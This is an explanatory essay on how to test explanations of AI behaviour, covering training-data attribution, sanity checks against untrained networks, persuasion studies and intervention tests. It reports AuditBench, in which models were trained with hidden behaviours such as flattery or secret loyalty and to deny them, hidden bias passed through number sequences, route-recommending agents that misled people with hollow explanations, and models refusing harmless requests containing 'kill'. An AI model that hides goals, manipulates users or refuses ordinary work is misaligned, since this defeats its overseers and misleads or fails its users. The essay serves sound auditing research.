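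To test this, developers could repeat the fine-tuning from a checkpoint saved before it began, leaving out the pairs. If the model stopped switching languages, that would be strong evidence that the pairs were necessary. But removing them would also remove some Russian text, which might matter by itself. A better comparison would keep the pairs but translate the responses into English, or restore the prompts to Russian, so that only the mismatch disappeared.

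Developers could also recreate the fault by taking a model that never switches and training it on English prompts with Finnish answers. If the explanation is right, the model should start answering English prompts in Finnish, especially those that read like translations from Finnish. More faulty pairs should generally produce more switching.

Together, these experiments could establish why the model developed the habit. They wouldn't show which features of a sentence it treats as signs of translation, or how it gets from those signs to a Russian answer. Developers who only want to prevent the fault in the next model may not need those details.

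### Tracing a behaviour to particular examples

In the language-switching case, researchers had a good idea of what to look for. When they don't, they can use training-data attribution, a set of methods for finding influential training examples. The most direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the results, but doing this for millions of examples takes far too much computation, so most methods estimate the effect.

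One of them, TracIn, follows the small adjustments that training makes to the weights. Suppose training on an example $z$ changes the weights by a step of size $\eta$. The change in the model's error on some other text $y$ is approximately

$$\Delta L(y) \approx -\eta \, \nabla L(y) \cdot \nabla L(z)$$

where $\nabla L$ lists how fast the error would change with each weight. If a model had only two weights, with $\nabla L(z) = (2, 1)$ and $\nabla L(y) = (3, -1)$, the product would be $2 \times 3 + 1 \times (-1) = 5$. A step of 0.01 would then reduce the error on $y$ by about 0.05. If $y$ is a Russian answer to an English prompt, a lower error means that the model has become more likely to give that answer. TracIn adds up these estimates over several checkpoints.

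The results aren't always easy to interpret. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model translated into Chinese a passage about playing frisbee with a dog. The influential training texts were English sentences about an entertainer's career, each followed by a Chinese translation, so their format seems to have mattered more than their subject. Barez and colleagues also describe experiments in which a model picked up another model's hidden bias from number sequences the other model had written, and nobody could have identified the cause by reading those sequences.

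Estimates like these can also be wrong, because small errors add up over a long training run and the order of the data affects the outcome. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that attribution after training can succeed, but that ordinary training doesn't guarantee the conditions for this.

Training a model again is slower but gives better evidence. Barez and colleagues report a recent experiment, Deep Ignorance, in which researchers removed texts likely to teach dangerous biology and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models didn't acquire that knowledge, and it was hard to add through later fine-tuning. This is good evidence that models trained on the full data get the knowledge from the removed texts.

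However, removing data can change what a model learns from the rest. In another study that Barez and colleagues cite, adding one person's private details to the training data made the model memorise about 7.5 times as much of other people's. Deleting some personal details could also increase memorisation of those that remained. So if developers removed only the faulty Russian pairs, the Spanish ones might affect the model differently, and the change in its behaviour wouldn't measure the influence of the Russian pairs alone.

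### When a true training story is wrong about one answer

Suppose developers trained many models with the faulty pairs and many without them, and found that the pairs raised the share of English prompts answered in another language from 1% to 4%. The pairs would be a cause of language switching. But if they never prevented a switch, about a quarter of the switched answers from models trained with them would have occurred anyway. Someone who blamed the pairs for a particular Russian answer would therefore have about a one-in-four chance of being wrong about that answer, even though the general explanation was true.

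Biderman and colleagues point out that attribution methods differ on this point. Some estimate the average effect an example would have if developers shuffled the data and trained again. Others keep the actual training run fixed and estimate how much each example affected this particular model. The estimates can differ because data that a model sees late in training influence it more. A faulty pair might matter little on average but a lot in the actual run if it came near the end. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two kinds of estimate.

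Even a correct account of how training shaped a particular model may not explain a particular output. Training on innocent phrases could have made a model refuse too often, while the word "kill" could have caused its refusal to help with the frozen process. To find out whether the word did, we would have to vary the request, as in the champagne test. That test showed that the model would have answered that message in Russian even without the vodka, though not where the habit of switching came from.

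## Tests that separate a true explanation from a plausible one

A test supports an explanation only to the extent that false explanations tend to fail it. The champagne test was a good one because it could easily have ruled out the obvious explanation, that the word "vodka" had prompted the Russian reply, and it did.

Bayes' theorem gives a way to compare tests on this point. If $T$ means that an explanation is true and $E$ is a result that we observe, then

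$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(\text{not } T \mid E)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid \text{not } T)}$$

The result multiplies the odds by the last fraction. Suppose, for illustration, that the threat story about the frozen process has a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a plausible story can be found for 90% of true mechanisms and 60% of false ones, and that 80% of true explanations and 10% of false ones pass an intervention test.

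| What we learn | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the story is true |
|---|---|---|
| It is plausible | 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 | 27% |
| It passes the intervention test | 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 | 67% |
| It is implausible | 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 | 6% |
| It fails the intervention test | 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.22 | 5% |

With these figures, we learn little when an explanation sounds plausible but a lot when it sounds implausible. This assumes that true mechanisms nearly always sound plausible, which is doubtful for neural networks. Few people would have guessed that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses separate routes to add two numbers. If only 60% of true mechanisms sounded plausible, we would learn nothing from plausibility.

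Nobody has measured these rates for explanations of AI models in general, but researchers have found out how easily bad explanations pass particular tests.

### Convincing people

The weakest test is whether an explanation convinces the people who read it. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, an AAMAS conference paper, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people maps with several routes, each marked with its travel time. Participants chose a route, saw an AI agent's recommendation, and chose again. The agents usually recommended a longer route, as they might if a shop had paid to have drivers sent past it, and gave no genuine reason for it. Even so, 44 of the 50 changed their route at least once.

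Two of the agents changed people's minds over 43% of the time. One wrote a long, entirely truthful but useless text about things like topography and traffic signals. The other compared its route only with slower ones. An agent that cited formulas succeeded 15% of the time, and one that flattered people succeeded 18% of the time. Another agent, which made a bad recommendation without explaining it, succeeded 10.7% of the time. It also listed the routes in order of speed, so the lack of an explanation may not account for the whole difference. At the end, 88% of participants chose to have one of the four explaining agents in their car.

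People also tend to prefer explanations in sentences. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compares highlighted words with text written by a language model as ways to explain a system that detects fake reviews. Participants preferred the text on all six measures, including satisfaction (an effect size of 1.27), trust (1.19) and persuasiveness (1.03). The effect size is the average preference divided by the spread of the answers, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. But these ratings don't show which kind of explanation described the system more accurately.

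When an explanation highlights words, readers have to work out for themselves why those words matter. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), some participants made up reasons that had no basis in the model's behaviour. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies in which people often found a language model's explanation persuasive even though the model's answer was wrong.

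### Untrained networks and a dead salmon

A network with random weights has learned nothing. If a method gives much the same explanation for it as for a trained network, the explanation can't depend on what the trained network learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this test to methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. The simplest of these methods calculates how much the score $S$ for a class would change with each pixel of the image $x$:

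$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

For a tiny model with the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the explanation is just the pair of weights $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights has to change the explanation. One test on real classifiers involved randomising their weights, starting from the last layer. Another used classifiers trained on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise.

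The simple method and GradCAM passed both tests. Two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a classifier. The outline of a bird seems a sensible explanation for the answer "bird", so a person who only looked at the map could easily miss the fault.

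Whether a method fails may also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a modified test with several objects in each image, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed.

The more explanations researchers test, the more likely it is that a false one will pass by chance. If ten false explanations each have an independent 10% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. In 2009 a team of neuroscientists showed how this can happen in brain scanning. They put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis tested a great many spots without correcting for chance matches.

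Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, list methods that have given plausible results on untrained networks. Besides highlighting, they include:

- probes
- sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features
- searches for circuits
- causal abstraction, which matches the steps of an algorithm to parts of a network

In an example of their own, they ran 300 sentences from film reviews through an untrained copy of BERT, an older language model, and a probe could tell positive sentences from negative ones better than chance. This is possible because even random weights can preserve some information about which words a sentence contains.

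*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that automatic labels for features often scored about as well on randomised networks as on trained ones, especially in larger models. The labels for the randomised networks may still have been correct, because most of the features there responded to only one or a few tokens and so were easy to label. In the trained networks, features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens, but the label scores didn't reflect this difference.

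Méloux and colleagues propose a statistical remedy. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to $B$ copies with random weights, and score each result in the same way. They then calculate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

A low value means a random network would rarely give such a good result. With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is $1/21 \approx 0.048$, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. If one random copy matches the trained network, the value rises to $2/21 \approx 0.095$ and the finding fails the test.

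In this test on BERT with 20 random copies, the probe for telling positive reviews from negative ones failed at every layer, although it did much better than guessing. A probe for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. Failing the test doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about whether a review is positive, because one random copy that scores well by chance can hide a real difference.

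Méloux and colleagues call this kind of check "a very low bar". An explanation that passes depends on something the network learned, but it may still describe it wrongly. The threat story fails even this check if it comes from someone who has read only the request and the refusal, because they would have told the same story if the model had refused at random.

### A microprocessor and models with planted behaviours

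Researchers can test a method more severely by applying it to something they already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied methods from brain research to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Engineers know exactly how this processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. Jonas and Kording asked whether the methods would reveal this from the chip's activity as it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

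The researchers first removed the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the rest stopped some games but not others. Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding two digits, which one game may need at that moment and another may not. It would therefore be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" just because Donkey Kong would not start without it. Researchers could make the same mistake about a network component if they removed it and the model stopped refusing requests.

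Other methods were also misleading. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although those transistors had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions of the chip found some connections correctly and missed others. Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods found real structure but fell far short of a satisfying understanding. They add that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running a game.

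Researchers can test sparse autoencoders on synthetic activations built from features they have chosen. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) mixed 3,200 features, some much rarer than others, and tried to recover them with four autoencoder designs. All four accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations, which would normally look like a success. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

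Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, but developers can plant a behaviour in a model and see whether an investigator finds it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

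The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which used another language model to write many varied prompts. Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped with some models but not others, and steering the model towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced good evidence, but the agent ignored it or couldn't tell it apart from noise, which shows that an explanation can contain the truth without informing its reader.

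The agent had to name a behaviour, not explain how the model produced it, so even a perfect score would leave the mechanism unknown. A method that finds planted behaviours may still miss natural ones, as seems to have happened with natural language autoencoders.

### Predicting new answers

If understanding supports correct inferences about other cases, people who have a good explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than people who don't. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, someone predicts the output from the input and the explanation. In counterfactual simulation, they see the input, output and explanation, then predict the model's output for a changed input. Forward simulation is easier to pass by accident, because the explanation can reveal the output being predicted.

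Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the counterfactual version on 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of questions. A typical question described a patient and asked whether the patient had heart disease. Five other models saw the answer and predicted what the first model would say about a similar patient, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

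$$\frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions. For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the result is $0.09/0.30 = 0.3$, which means the explanation removed 30% of the errors. The real explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or between 11% and 36.5% of the possible improvement.

Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less than a model's own explanations, even when the other models were more capable. This is good evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about how it decides. The models explained their own choices somewhat better than onlookers did, whereas Nisbett and Wilson thought that an onlooker could explain people's choices as well as the people themselves.

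However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one question, a car would kill four men unless it swerved and killed four women. GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both cases. Anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would again choose not to swerve.

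*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations also help people predict a model's answers more accurately. Participants saw a model's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted its answer to a variant, such as one about a sports car. The human study used 50 questions with seven variants each. When two language models did the same task, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker one and 15 for the stronger one, which was already more accurate without them. The gains also depended on how the researchers wrote the variants, so an explanation that helps on one set of questions may not help on another.

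The results for unusual behaviour are worse. Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models to explain odd replies to open-ended prompts, and the explanations didn't help any of five predictors. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because they were confident, specific and often wrong. Explanations may have been more useful for the medical questions because there were fewer possible causes. A patient's profile lists only a few facts, whereas almost anything in a long prompt could have caused a strange reply.

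Highlighting seems to help people even less than written explanations do. Leavitt and Morcos describe one study in which it didn't improve people's predictions of a model that answered questions about images, and another in which it helped only slightly.

A false explanation can pass a prediction test if the new cases resemble the old ones. The office technician predicted every refusal correctly while blaming the wrong word. To catch this mistake, a tester has to choose requests for which the competing explanations lead to different predictions.

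### Interventions

Researchers can test an explanation by intervening on a model or its input, and the explanation fails if the output doesn't change as predicted. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies this test to inputs by checking whether the concepts that most affect a model's answer are the ones mentioned in its explanation.

Researchers can also swap internal states between two inputs, as in the experiment that made a model treat Dallas as a city in California. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) scores such swaps by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm that supposedly describes it.

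Barez and colleagues recommend asking whether a component is necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour. If $M$ is how often the behaviour occurs, their measures are, in simplified form,

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without}}}{M}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{alone}}}{M}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{target}}|}{\sum |\Delta|}$$

where $M_{\text{without}}$ is how often it occurs when the component is disabled, $M_{\text{alone}}$ is how often it occurs when only that component works normally, and each $\Delta$ is the effect of disabling the component on one behaviour. The sum covers the target behaviour and the others that researchers choose for comparison.

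Suppose a model refuses 40% of harmless requests that contain "kill", and a researcher attributes these refusals to one circuit. Disabling the circuit reduces the false refusal rate to 10%, so its necessity is $1 - 0.10/0.40 = 0.75$. When only this circuit works normally, the model refuses 30% of these requests, so its sufficiency is also 0.75. But disabling it also cuts refusals of violent requests from 95% to 65%. Both effects are 30 percentage points, so the specificity is only 0.5. The researcher was right that the circuit contributes to false refusals, but a developer who removed it would also lose many justified refusals.

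Barez and colleagues also recommend disabling random components of the same size for comparison, because a model might refuse less after almost any damage.

A true explanation can fail an intervention test if other parts of the network take over from the one that researchers disable. More seriously, a false explanation can pass. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained networks. Accuracy was this high because the researchers allowed a complicated, non-linear mapping between the algorithm's steps and the network's activations, and a flexible enough mapping can make almost any algorithm fit. Allowing only linear mappings prevents this, but requires assuming that the network stores information linearly.

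Korznikov and colleagues found a similar weakness in a test of whether features can be used to edit a model's behaviour precisely. Autoencoders with important parts kept at or near random values scored 0.73, and fully trained ones scored 0.72.

Researchers can therefore achieve the 10% pass rate for false explanations in the Bayesian example only by restricting what counts as a match. If 60% of false explanations could pass, a pass would multiply the odds by only $0.8/0.6 \approx 1.3$, less than plausibility did. Several different accounts may pass even a strict test, as in the experiments on XOR networks.

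### Choosing a test

Tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their results can vary between tasks and models. It therefore makes sense to choose a test according to what the explanation is for. Martens and colleagues list five purposes of explanations. They don't match tests to these purposes, but the following choices seem reasonable.

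| Purpose | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Persuading people to adopt a system | Check whether people follow its good advice more often and its bad advice less often. Trust ratings alone aren't enough. |
| Justifying a decision to the person it affects | Change the facts that the explanation cites and run the decision again. |
| Revealing a mistake in one output | Compare how many wrong answers people catch with and without the explanation. |
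| Improving the model | Intervene on the supposed cause, check for side effects, and count how many faults developers fix with and without the explanation. |
| Learning how the model works | Compare it with untrained networks, then intervene where the competing explanations make different predictions. |

The user with the frozen process can run the second test in a few seconds by typing "stop" instead of "kill". Someone who wants to rule out a hidden aim has a much harder job, because they have no suspected cause to vary.

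Tests with planted behaviours give some idea of how much a failed search should lower our suspicion that a model has a hidden behaviour. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that it has one, and we search with the best tool from *AuditBench*. If natural behaviours are as easy to find as planted ones, the search would miss a real one 42% of the time. Finding nothing would therefore multiply the odds by 0.42 at best, leaving a chance of almost 10% that the behaviour is there.
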